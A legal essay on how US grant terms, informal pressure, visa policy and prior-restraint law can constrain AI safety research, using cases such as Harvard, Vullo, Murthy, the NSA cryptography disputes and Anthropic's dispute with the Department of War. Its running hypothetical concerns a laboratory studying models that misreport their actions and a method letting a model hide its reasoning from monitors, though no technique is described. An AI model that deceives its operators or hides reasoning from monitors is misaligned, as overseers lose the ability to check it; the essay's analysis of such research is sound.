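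The vagueness argument has weakened too. In *Finley*, the arts funding case, the justices said that imprecise standards matter less when the government acts as a patron than when it regulates. But *Finley* concerned standards for choosing whom to fund. An official who may block a finished paper because it could embarrass the agency has a different kind of power, close to a licensing censor's. I expect a court today would strike down Stanford's clause as written, mainly because of the words about the agency, and uphold one that protected only patients' privacy or trade secrets.

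### Directive 189 and review before publication

Federally funded scientists have a second protection, from the White House instead of the courts. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology from open scientific literature, and some wanted controls on unclassified research. President Ronald Reagan settled the dispute in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. He defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development. Agencies were to classify such research if national security required control over it. Otherwise they could not restrict how researchers conducted or reported it, unless a statute allowed it.

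Officials must therefore either formally classify the work, preferably before they award the grant, or let the author publish freely. They are not supposed to leave the work unclassified and then ask the author to withhold it.

The directive is a president's instruction to his agencies, so researchers can't rely on it in court as they could on a statute, and a later president can withdraw it. It also protects only fundamental research, so its effect depends largely on who decides which projects qualify. The Defense Department's standard contract clause on disclosure forbids contractors to release unclassified information about their work without written approval, which they must request at least ten business days before release. The clause exempts fundamental research, but only if the contracting officer has agreed in writing that the project qualifies.

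A university therefore has to negotiate whether the exemption applies before it signs. The deception laboratory has a good claim to the exemption if it proposes to study why models misreport their actions. But if it proposes to build a deception detector for a particular military system, officials can call that development and insist on reviewing its papers. Many universities turn down such terms, partly because they can also lose the fundamental research exclusion in export law if a sponsor can veto publication.

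Companies that sponsor university research often ask for a month or two to review drafts, so that they can remove confidential data and file patents. Few people object to this delay, and a federal agency could ask for the same without much legal risk. The arrangement becomes a problem when the sponsor can also block publication.

### Conditions on the whole institution

Some conditions have little to do with the funded project. On 11 April 2025, federal officials told Harvard University that to keep its federal funding it had to, among other changes, reduce the power of faculty whom the officials considered more committed to activism than scholarship and have an outside party audit every department for "viewpoint diversity". Harvard refused on 14 April, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion of its grants.

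Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard on 3 September 2025. She held that the government had tried to impose unconstitutional conditions and had retaliated against the university for refusing them. The government said it was responding to campus antisemitism, but she found little connection between antisemitism and the medical and scientific grants it had cut. She also held that officials had skipped the procedure that civil rights law requires before an agency ends funding over discrimination. The government appealed in December 2025.

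Harvard's case was clear under the 2013 test, because the political balance of the philosophy department cannot be read as part of the project a cancer grant funds. The case matters more for its scale, since the officials used research money to pressure people who had never applied for any of it.

The law firm Hunton reports in *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* (2026) that the NSF and the National Institutes of Health have added certifications about diversity programmes, foreign influence and other priorities to their grant terms. Some of these certifications cover more than the funded activity, so a university has to examine everything it does before one of its laboratories can accept a grant.

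The Ninth Circuit's *County of King v. Turner* (2026) is the main appellate ruling on terms like these, although it concerned homelessness and transport grants. Thirty-one cities, counties and local agencies had won federal grants when two departments added conditions to carry out the president's executive orders. Recipients had to certify that they ran no programmes that violated anti-discrimination law, and agree that their compliance with that law was "material" to the government's payments. Those with homelessness grants could not use the money to promote "gender ideology", elective abortion or illegal immigration, and had to check immigration status through a federal system or an approved equivalent.

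The judges decided the case on 25 August 2026 without reaching the constitutional claims. They reasoned that the power to attach conditions to federal money belongs to Congress, so an agency may impose only the conditions that Congress has authorised. The housing department pointed to a provision that allowed terms needed to run the homelessness programme in "an effective and efficient manner". Judge Margaret McKeown read that phrase in light of the seven specific duties listed before it, such as monitoring projects and keeping accounts. She held that it covered terms that would help the programme house people, but did not let the department enforce unrelated views on public controversies.

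To show how far the ban on promoting an idea could reach, she described a case manager at a federally funded shelter who uses a transgender visitor's chosen name and helps the visitor find counselling. The homelessness statute allows this, but an official might call it promoting gender ideology and end the grant.

The word "material" mattered because of the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from people who defraud it. The government normally has to prove that a false statement was material to its decision to pay, and a recipient that signed the condition would have conceded much of that point in advance. A university would run the same risk by signing any certification worded this way, and its lawyers would probably want to avoid anything that might count as a violation.

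Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented in part. He argued that Congress had left the executive to judge what is effective, and that money spent promoting an unrelated cause is not available for housing. He thought the materiality clause only stated that obeying the law is important, and that a recipient could still contest materiality before a jury. But he agreed with his colleagues that the anti-discrimination certification could not extend to programmes that receive no federal money, which the government had conceded at the hearing.

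The ruling lets researchers challenge a clause on the ground that no statute authorizes the agency to impose it, without relying on free speech. This challenge may fail against the NSF, because Congress gave it a far broader purpose than housing the homeless, and a term about how to do science is easier to connect to that purpose than a term about abortion is to a shelter. Bumatay's view would leave researchers even less to argue.

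### The proposed grant rule of 2026

The government has meanwhile tried to write many such conditions into one regulation for all agencies. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), which the White House budget office published on 29 May with more than 40 agencies, would revise the common rules for federal grants. Several of its terms bear on research:

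- Senior appointees would review discretionary grants before any award, and peer review would remain advisory. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, which opposes the proposal, quotes the test: awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".
- An agency could end a grant that did not serve its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". It could also suspend work for up to 90 days.
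- Grantees could not charge publication costs to a grant unless a statute required them or the agency approved them in advance, case by case.
- No grant could "fund, promote, encourage, subsidize, or facilitate" unlawful diversity practices, gender ideology or the gender transition of anyone under 19.
- Grantees could not use federal money for collaborations with certain foreign countries and entities without an exception, though they could still use other money.

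The budget office's account of past waste lists "AI-powered social media censorship tools" among grants that should not have been made. A later list could plausibly include work on loss of control.

The office relies on the 2013 decision to defend the terms. It argues that they are permitted because they apply only to work done under a grant and leave recipients free to say anything with their own resources. That is right about most of the text, but it does not answer the other objection, that officials may not punish disfavoured views within a programme either. The Ninth Circuit had accepted that objection in *Thakur* three days before the proposal came out.

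One provision seems to fail even the office's own test. An organisation that passes part of a grant on to another, as a university does when it hires a smaller laboratory, would have to ensure that the smaller one "does not take actions that could significantly damage the reputation" of the agency or the federal government. This requirement is not limited to work done with the grant. Its wording also resembles the phrase "adverse effects on the Federal agency" in Stanford's contract. If the deception laboratory had such a subgrant and published evidence that a model used by the government deceives its operators, the paper might well damage the agency's reputation. The agency could then order the university to end the subgrant, or could end the university's own grant.

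Under the rule on publication costs, a laboratory could still publish, and computer scientists can post papers online for free. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund nevertheless calls the rule a veto over researchers' participation in scientific exchange, and case-by-case approval does give officials a chance to look at each paper. If they paid the fees for reassuring results but refused them for alarming ones, that would be viewpoint discrimination.

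The public filed nearly half a million comments on the proposed grant rule (Chemnick, *Trump grant rule sparks fears of politicized federal funding*, 2026). Congress then barred the budget office from finalising the proposal, or a substantially similar one, until 11 December 2026, through section 157 of the stopgap spending law that the president signed on 2 September (BDO, *More Than a Funding Extension*, 2026). Later that month the White House considered an executive order that would have let political appointees block medical research grants. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected, and the White House reportedly backed away within days (Akin, *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming*).

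The budget office has not given up the proposal. Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) reported that the office scheduled consultations with tribal governments for 9 and 10 November and said it would consider their views before taking final action. As of 5 December, the block has six days left unless Congress extends it.

### People who work for the state

A government has more control over its own staff than over its grantees. *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) concerned a Los Angeles prosecutor who said his superiors had punished him for writing a memo that criticised a search warrant. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. It held that public employees who speak as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for that speech. When employees speak outside those duties, courts weigh their interest in speaking on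 public matters against the employer's interest in running its service.

Taken literally, the rule would leave professors at public universities without protection for their research, since research is what the state pays them to do. Justice David Souter raised this in dissent, and the majority said it was not deciding whether the rule applied to "speech related to scholarship or teaching". The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund reads those words as an endorsement of academic freedom, but the Court only left the question open. The fund also cites decisions from the Fourth, Sixth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits that do protect academic speech.

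Scientists employed by federal agencies are in a weaker position. Their papers are official work, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether a government laboratory counts as a place of scholarship. CAISI, the federal centre that tests advanced AI models, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which reviews its staff's papers before publication. The institute's parent, the Commerce Department, issued an order in 2008 that requires approval for research communications but bars officials from basing that decision on a paper's implications for policy or budgets. The order is a useful safeguard, but the department can change it.

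Intelligence agencies impose much stricter conditions. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to when he joined. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take all his profits, without full briefing or oral argument. The Court thought the agreement was a reasonable way to protect secrets, because an author can't always tell what will harm an intelligence source.

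Such duties usually last for life. If a researcher leaves the National Security Agency for the deception laboratory, she may have to send the agency her drafts on subjects related to her old work, and her co-authors would then have to wait for its answer. Some of the laboratory's work would therefore be subject to government review, even though the laboratory itself never agreed to it.

### Three clauses for the deception laboratory

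Suppose the laboratory's next grant agreement bars it from spending any of the money on research into loss of human control. The clause is probably valid, because it limits what the government is buying and the staff may still study the subject with a foundation's money. The laboratory would have to keep the two projects apart, with separate time records and perhaps separate computing accounts, which is tedious but possible. It would have a better case against the clause if the agency had added it after the award, or if the clause forbade "promoting fears" about loss of control. That wording singles out one opinion, and no one could say in advance which findings would count.

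A grant might instead let the staff study what they like but forbid them to publish any paper from it without the agency's approval. If the work is unclassified fundamental research, this clause conflicts with Reagan's directive, and the university should raise the conflict before it signs. In court the laboratory would rely on Stanford's case, and its chances would depend on the grounds on which officials could refuse approval. If the agency gives the laboratory confidential access to a company's unreleased model, it can reasonably insist on removing the company's secrets from a paper. But a clause that lets officials refuse for any reason, or to avoid embarrassment, gives them the power that Greene struck down.

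Under a third clause, nobody in the laboratory may work on loss of control while the grant lasts, whoever funds the work. This would be very hard to defend under the 2013 decision, because the government would be using a grant for one project to stop another that it doesn't fund. The agency's best reply would be that the restriction protects the funded work, which is sometimes true. If the agency hires the laboratory to test a company's models, it can surely forbid the staff to take that company's money for similar work in the meantime, since the tests would otherwise be worth little. But that term concerns who pays the testers, whatever they expect to find. A ban on the topic itself doesn't make the tests more reliable, and the agency would have trouble giving another reason for it.

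## Informal requests, pressure and retaliation

An official who wants a laboratory to drop a line of work can call and ask, even without a contract clause. Officials make many such calls, and most are lawful. Some are useful, since a security agency may know things about an adversary that a professor does not.

The First Amendment allows officials to persuade people, however forcefully, by giving reasons and leaving the decision to the listener. It forbids them to coerce people or retaliate against them over protected speech. An official coerces people when she threatens to use government power against them unless they stop speaking or stop helping someone else speak. She retaliates when she uses that power against them because of something they have already said. Officials rarely put threats in writing, so most lawsuits depend on what a polite request meant to the person who received it.

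### How courts tell a request from a threat

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. It had no power to ban anything, but its members sent distributors lists of titles they found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that the commission could recommend prosecution for obscenity. They gave the same lists to the police. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books, and a police officer visited to ask what he had done about them.

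Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for them. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which a distributor was free to ignore. Justice William Brennan answered that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. He treated the lists as censorship without the safeguards a court would have provided.

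The modern version of the test comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that many of their policies broke state law, but that she would overlook violations unrelated to guns if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this would be coercion if true. Under the test, a plaintiff must describe conduct that a person could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

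Lower courts usually look at the official's words and tone, her regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepted these as useful guides and gave weight to authority, because people find it harder to ignore someone who can fine them. Some of the NRA's insurance was illegal, and Vullo could prosecute those violations, but she could not offer insurers leniency in exchange for ending their dealings with a political opponent. The Second Circuit still held in 2025 that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages when the law was not clear at the time.

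*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks later, shows how hard it is to sue when officials press a company and the company then restricts someone else. White House, health and FBI officials had repeatedly urged social media platforms, sometimes angrily, to remove posts about covid-19 and elections. Two states and five users, three of them doctors who opposed lockdowns or other pandemic policies, asked the courts to order the officials to stop. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that none of them had standing, the right to bring the case.

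To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The users wanted to prevent future censorship, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of one of these officials' actions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found that the users could not tie particular removals to particular officials, because the platforms had begun moderating such posts before most of the contacts and had their own reasons to continue. She also found that the officials had mostly stopped contacting the platforms by the time of the lawsuit, so an order against them might change nothing. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought at least one user had shown enough to have standing. He warned that officials would learn to coerce platforms in more sophisticated ways than Vullo had.

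The Court never decided whether the officials had coerced the platforms. Together, the two 2024 cases favour plaintiffs who can show that officials used a specific threat to make others cut ties with them. A researcher whose employer or publisher quietly gives in to a call from an official is closer to the users in *Murthy*.

### The cryptographers and the NSA, 1977 to 1981

Informal pressure on security research has a long history in the United States. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had had the subject almost to itself.

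In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, about a symposium at Cornell University that October. He warned that members who discussed cryptography with foreigners might break the arms export regulations, which carried prison terms. Meyer signed as an ordinary member of the society, but journalists soon found that he worked for the NSA.

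The agency denied any part in the letter, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. The letter still affected how researchers shared their work. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could protect Martin Hellman, a professor, better than his students, so he read their papers for them at Cornell while they stood beside him. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped mailing out copies of a paper on the RSA encryption method until its lawyers were satisfied. No court would have found the letter coercive, because Meyer had no authority over the recipients, but the researchers could not know at the time whether he spoke for the agency.

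Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, preferred to negotiate openly. He wanted some way to see papers before publication, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group with mathematicians, lawyers and an NSA representative. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Authors could send manuscripts to the NSA, which might ask them to change or withhold something, but they were free to refuse. An advisory committee would consider disputes. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the system would harm research more than it would help security. Some researchers submitted papers, but the arrangement later fell out of use.

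Voluntary review of this kind is lawful persuasion if authors can in fact refuse without penalty. The agency can explain a danger that the author may not see, and the author still decides what to publish. An author who also depends on the agency for money is less able to refuse, as a dispute in 1980 showed.

In August 1980 an NSF official telephoned Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, to say that the foundation would not fund the cryptographic part of his grant proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. The NSF already sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for technical review. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared that the agency would want control over what he published, and he told reporters that the two agencies seemed to be colluding. Officials eventually agreed that both agencies could support cryptography, and the NSF funded his proposal.

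A change of funder can therefore restrict publication much as a secrecy rule would. The NSF gave grants on the understanding that scientists would publish, while an intelligence agency may classify work it pays for or insist on approving papers. Without any order to keep quiet, Adleman would have lost a grant that let him publish and been offered one that might not, and the government could have described the exchange as an administrative matter between agencies.

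Whether officials can constitutionally move a researcher from the NSF to a more secretive funder depends on why they do it and what happens if he refuses. If both agencies offer money and he can choose, he has lost nothing. If the NSF withdraws in order to leave him with the secretive funder, the transfer looks like the use of subsidies to suppress ideas that the justices warned against in *Finley*. But a judge would need proof of that purpose, and officials could plausibly say, often truthfully, that another agency is better placed to fund the work. Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research helps the researcher a little, since it applies to the NSA too. If the NSF told the deception laboratory that a military agency would now pay for its work on evading monitors, the staff should ask what the new publication terms are before agreeing, and whether the NSF would reconsider if they declined.

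### The NSA's request to AI companies in 2026

Forty-five years after the study group reported, the NSA reportedly asked for more than the chance to review some manuscripts. AI companies test whether their unreleased models can break encryption, partly to learn the danger before release. The tests are therefore both AI safety research and cryptography, and in 2026 the models began to succeed at them.

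Officials have said little on the record about the pause request. On 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal offices said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wrote on 5 December that it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", a set of voluntary commitments, but he did not mention a pause. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there had been a discovery and that it was "new" and "valid".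 He did not confirm the request.

Everything known about the NSA's request comes from unnamed sources. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that three companies had complied. Its sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had nearly stopped its work in November (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

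Other accounts are less definite about how much work stopped. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had paused. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff not to put cryptography questions to the company's models and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", but the company did not end the work altogether. These reports may all be right, because a company could stop open-ended searches for new attacks while a few people continue to test models before release. Anthropic could publish four papers on 30 November, during its reported pause, because it had the results by 16 November, when it sent them to outside cryptographers.

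Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say they promptly told the government and have consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also write that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

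The companies neither confirm nor deny that the NSA asked for a pause, and they do not announce one. In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), AFP inferred from the remark about slowing research that the tests were continuing. That inference is weak, because a company can think a pause unwise and still observe it.

The NSA has also shared further-reaching proposals with the companies, according to Reuters. They would require government security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work with AI, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption with AI. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A mandatory first look would turn the voluntary review of 1981 into a licensing rule, which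 the government would have to defend as a prior restraint.

On the public evidence, the request to pause looks like persuasion. No one has reported that an official threatened a company, and the companies had their own reasons to agree, since they rely on the same encryption as everyone else. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

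The context makes this less certain. The government buys from these companies, reviews their models before release, and imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, a few months after labeling the company a security risk. An executive who remembers this may not feel free to refuse an NSA official's request, even if the official intends no threat. But as long as the companies agree, probably no one can bring the question before a court. An outside cryptographer who wanted to read the results would face the problem that defeated the users in *Murthy*, because the company may have withheld them for its own reasons.

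### Whether a pause is a good idea

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, published the best-known objection that same week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography is trustworthy because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, though her argument is a standard one among cryptographers.

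One argument for restraint is that research can be stolen, while a weakness that nobody has found cannot. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' unfinished work and use it to make progress of its own, VandeHei reports, and the companies secure themselves without outside supervision. Another argument is that although a software company can patch a bug in days, replacing the encryption in banks, governments and old equipment takes years, and a method of attack that leaked during that time could do damage everywhere at once.

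Neither side wants immediate publication, but they disagree about whether a secret result inside a laboratory is safer than no result. The answer seems to depend mostly on timing. If the companies are many months ahead of everyone else, a pause during the migration could prevent an attack from existing while the old encryption is still in use. If rivals are close behind, a pause mainly keeps defenders from learning which systems to replace first. Goldwasser is surely right that discoveries can't be contained forever, but the officials only need to delay this one for a while. That reasoning makes a pause without an end date much harder to defend.

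Secrecy also does harm. Rumours about Anthropic's findings spread for days before it published, and bitcoin fell sharply in the week that followed. The published results had no practical effect on today's systems. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi quotes a critic, Elliot Glazer, who blamed everyone who had kept the papers secret for causing "unnecessary panic". But thezvi points out that there was reason to worry, because the companies were also holding other findings that did prompt the NSA's warning.

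Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Glazer's. She wishes everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure, since Anthropic had already given the papers to cryptographers who could judge them. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), those cryptographers welcomed such research by AI companies as long as the companies disclose it responsibly. They also urged the companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. This information would help defenders and give little to attackers, and the companies can produce it only by continuing the tests.

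### The Anthropic case

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, is the clearest recent example of alleged retaliation against an AI company. Anthropic supplied the department with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model for government use, under terms that forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. From the autumn of 2025 the department insisted on terms that allowed "all lawful uses".

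Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He thought that AI could make surveillance far more intrusive and that the model was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and he said so publicly in an essay in January 2026 and a statement in February. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, told him at a meeting that month that if the company did not agree, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and might use the Defense Production Act to compel supply. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, Hegseth raised no concern at the meeting that the model was unsafe or insecure.

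Anthropic held to its terms. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He also directed the department to apply the supply-chain label, which officials normally reserve for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying.

Anthropic sued in two courts because two statutes allow such a designation, and challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin, who had also heard the University of California researchers' case, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026, finding that the company would probably prove retaliation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, but had not yet decided whether it was lawful. The judges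 weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with military purchasing during the conflict with Iran, and deferred to the military.

The California court later ruled for Anthropic on the merits and struck down all three measures. It applied the usual test for retaliation, which requires the plaintiff to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech. The court found that the government could not show this, because officials had aimed at the company's "rhetoric and ideology".

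The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had refused a contract term, which is conduct and not speech, and that a customer may stop buying from a supplier who won't agree to its terms. They also argued, on security grounds, that a company that objects to how the military uses its model might disable or alter it during an operation. They denied that the label had hurt Anthropic's reputation, citing its growing revenue.

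The argument about contract terms is valid but limited. Nobody has a right to sell software to the army, and a general may sensibly prefer a tool without a list of forbidden uses. The court did not require the department to buy anything. But a customer who stops buying from a company does not normally forbid others to buy from it. The judge reasoned that branding the company a risk and cutting it off from contractors was "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power". The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

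The court found that the government's security argument rested on a factual error. Anthropic can't change Claude Gov after the government installs it, and it can't see or intervene in what users do with it. Officials had also shown interest in Mythos, a newer and more powerful Anthropic model, while calling the company a danger, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit judges may still defer to the government more than the California court did, because courts are reluctant to second-guess military judgments in wartime. Mondaq warns that they could reach the opposite conclusion, and the government could also appeal in California.

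A government's decision to stop buying from a company can be unlawful if the motive is punishment. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish haulier in Kansas said that the county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects existing contractors from such retaliation, subject to the government's interests as a customer. It did not decide whether this protection covers a company bidding for its first contract. So the department could have let Anthropic's contract lapse over the two forbidden uses. The case against President Trump's order is strong because he extended the boycott to agencies that had no objection to those terms, and announced it the day after Amodei's public statement.

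Friend-of-the-court briefs described people who had become hesitant to join the debate about AI, and the judge relied on the briefs in finding a chilling effect. A large company can afford two lawsuits at once, but a university group that has a defence grant and wants to publish an argument against autonomous weapons may well choose another topic.

### Visas for technology researchers

Many AI researchers in American laboratories are foreign citizens, so officials can also put pressure on them through their visas. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom he considered responsible for censoring Americans. In December the State Department applied the policy to five Europeans, including the heads of groups that study disinformation and online hate, and a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms.

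The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of people who study technology companies, sued over the policy in 2026. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, it argues that the government is treating research on online harms as censorship and punishing noncitizens for their views. It also says the policy has made members who are not on any list hesitant to publish, travel or speak publicly.

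The Supreme Court's decision in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) supports the government. American professors had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and officials refused him entry. The Court held that officials need only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for such a refusal, even when Americans want to hear the speaker. The State Department can also argue that its policy protects free speech, since it targets foreigners who pressed American companies to remove Americans' posts. That description might fit a regulator who threatened a platform with fines, but it is much less apt for a researcher who counted hateful posts and published the total.

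Noncitizen researchers already in the country have a better claim than those applying from abroad. In September 2025, in a case about the administration's attempts to deport campus activists, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, held that noncitizens lawfully in the United States have the same free speech rights as citizens. Unlike the users in *Murthy*, the coalition's members do not have to guess whether an official or a company caused the harm, because the government itself grants and revokes visas. They must still show that their fear of losing a visa is reasonable.

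The visa policy does not mention AI safety, but it could affect some safety researchers if officials came to regard work on making models refuse harmful requests as a kind of censorship. If one postdoctoral researcher at the deception laboratory lost a visa, a project could end even though no agency had tried to stop it.

### Requests to hold back models

Officials have also asked companies to delay or withdraw whole models. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it as sensible caution.

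He may be right about the caution. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption is a good candidate for delay, and the NSA has more expertise than any other agency to judge it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous, as most safety researchers would want, or to retaliate against its maker for criticising the president. A company that wants its next model approved also has good reason not to complain.

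Secret requests also affect researchers who never receive them. Independent groups usually study a model after its release, and while a company withholds one, they cannot test it or learn what the government found. If officials published even a short account of each refusal, without the dangerous details, abusive and legitimate requests would both be easier to recognise.

### A telephone call to the laboratory

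Suppose the deception laboratory is about to post a paper on a method that lets a model hide its reasoning from monitors. An NSA scientist calls the laboratory's director, explains that several government systems rely on such monitors, and asks for ninety days to fix them. This is persuasion, and the director might well agree, since companies routinely get that much time when someone reports a software bug.

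The same words might instead come from the official who decides next month whether to renew the laboratory's grant. If she didn't mention the grant or any other consequence, the laboratory would probably lose in court, though the court would consider her authority and whether the director reasonably felt threatened. The laboratory's case would be much stronger if she added that she hoped nothing would complicate the renewal. If she offered to overlook a lapse in the laboratory's accounts in return for its silence, she would be making roughly the offer that the NRA accused Vullo of making.

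The director may give in and tell a doctoral student to withdraw the paper. At a private university, the student then has the problem from *Murthy*. The director is not a government official, so the student has to show that the call caused the director's decision, which may have had other reasons, such as doubts about the results. A dated note of the call or an email from the director explaining his decision could settle the question.

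If the director refuses and publishes, and the agency ends the grant two weeks later, the laboratory can claim retaliation. The paper is protected speech, and losing a grant would deter most people from publishing another. The timing suggests a motive but may not prove it, and the agency can argue that it had already planned to cut the programme. The laboratory would want internal emails from before the call, which it can usually get only after a judge lets the lawsuit proceed. Like the constitutional claims in *Thakur*, the retaliation claim has a good chance of staying out of the Court of Federal Claims.

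## Secrecy orders and bans on publication

An official can ask a laboratory not to publish its research, but the government needs a legal order to stop a laboratory that refuses. American courts call an order against publication a prior restraint and treat it as the most serious restriction on speech. A judge can impose one by injunction, or an agency can do so by refusing a licence to publish.

The government can also let people publish and prosecute them afterwards. The threat of ten years in prison will probably keep a physicist quiet even without an injunction. But in a prosecution the public has already seen the work, and the government must convince a jury that the author broke a law passed by Congress. With an injunction, one judge decides, often within days and partly on secret evidence. If the author publishes anyway, the judge can punish her for disobeying, and she generally cannot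 defend herself by showing that the order was mistaken.

### Troopships and the Pentagon Papers

The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In the autumn of 1927 a Minneapolis paper, *The Saturday Press*, published nine issues accusing the police chief and other officials of tolerating gangsters. The county attorney, whom the paper had also attacked, sued under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodicals, and a judge barred the publishers from ever publishing such a paper again. The law allowed a paper to be shut down unless its publishers proved that their charges were true and published with good motives, which Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called "of the essence of censorship". He wrote that officials who think a newspaper has lied about them should sue for libel.

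Hughes allowed a few exceptions. He wrote that nobody would question a wartime government's power to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. That example has shaped the law ever since. A sailing date is a single fact of little value to most readers, but an enemy submarine crew could act on it the same night.

Forty years later the government asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the ban, and each of the nine justices wrote a separate opinion.

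Lawyers now quote the test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that courts could never stop the press from publishing news. Justice William Brennan would have allowed a ban only on proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. He complained that the government's whole case rested on what "could", "might" or "may" happen.

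Stewart was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, and White was confident that publication would do substantial damage. Both still voted for the newspapers, so neither thought probable and serious harm was enough to justify a ban on publication.

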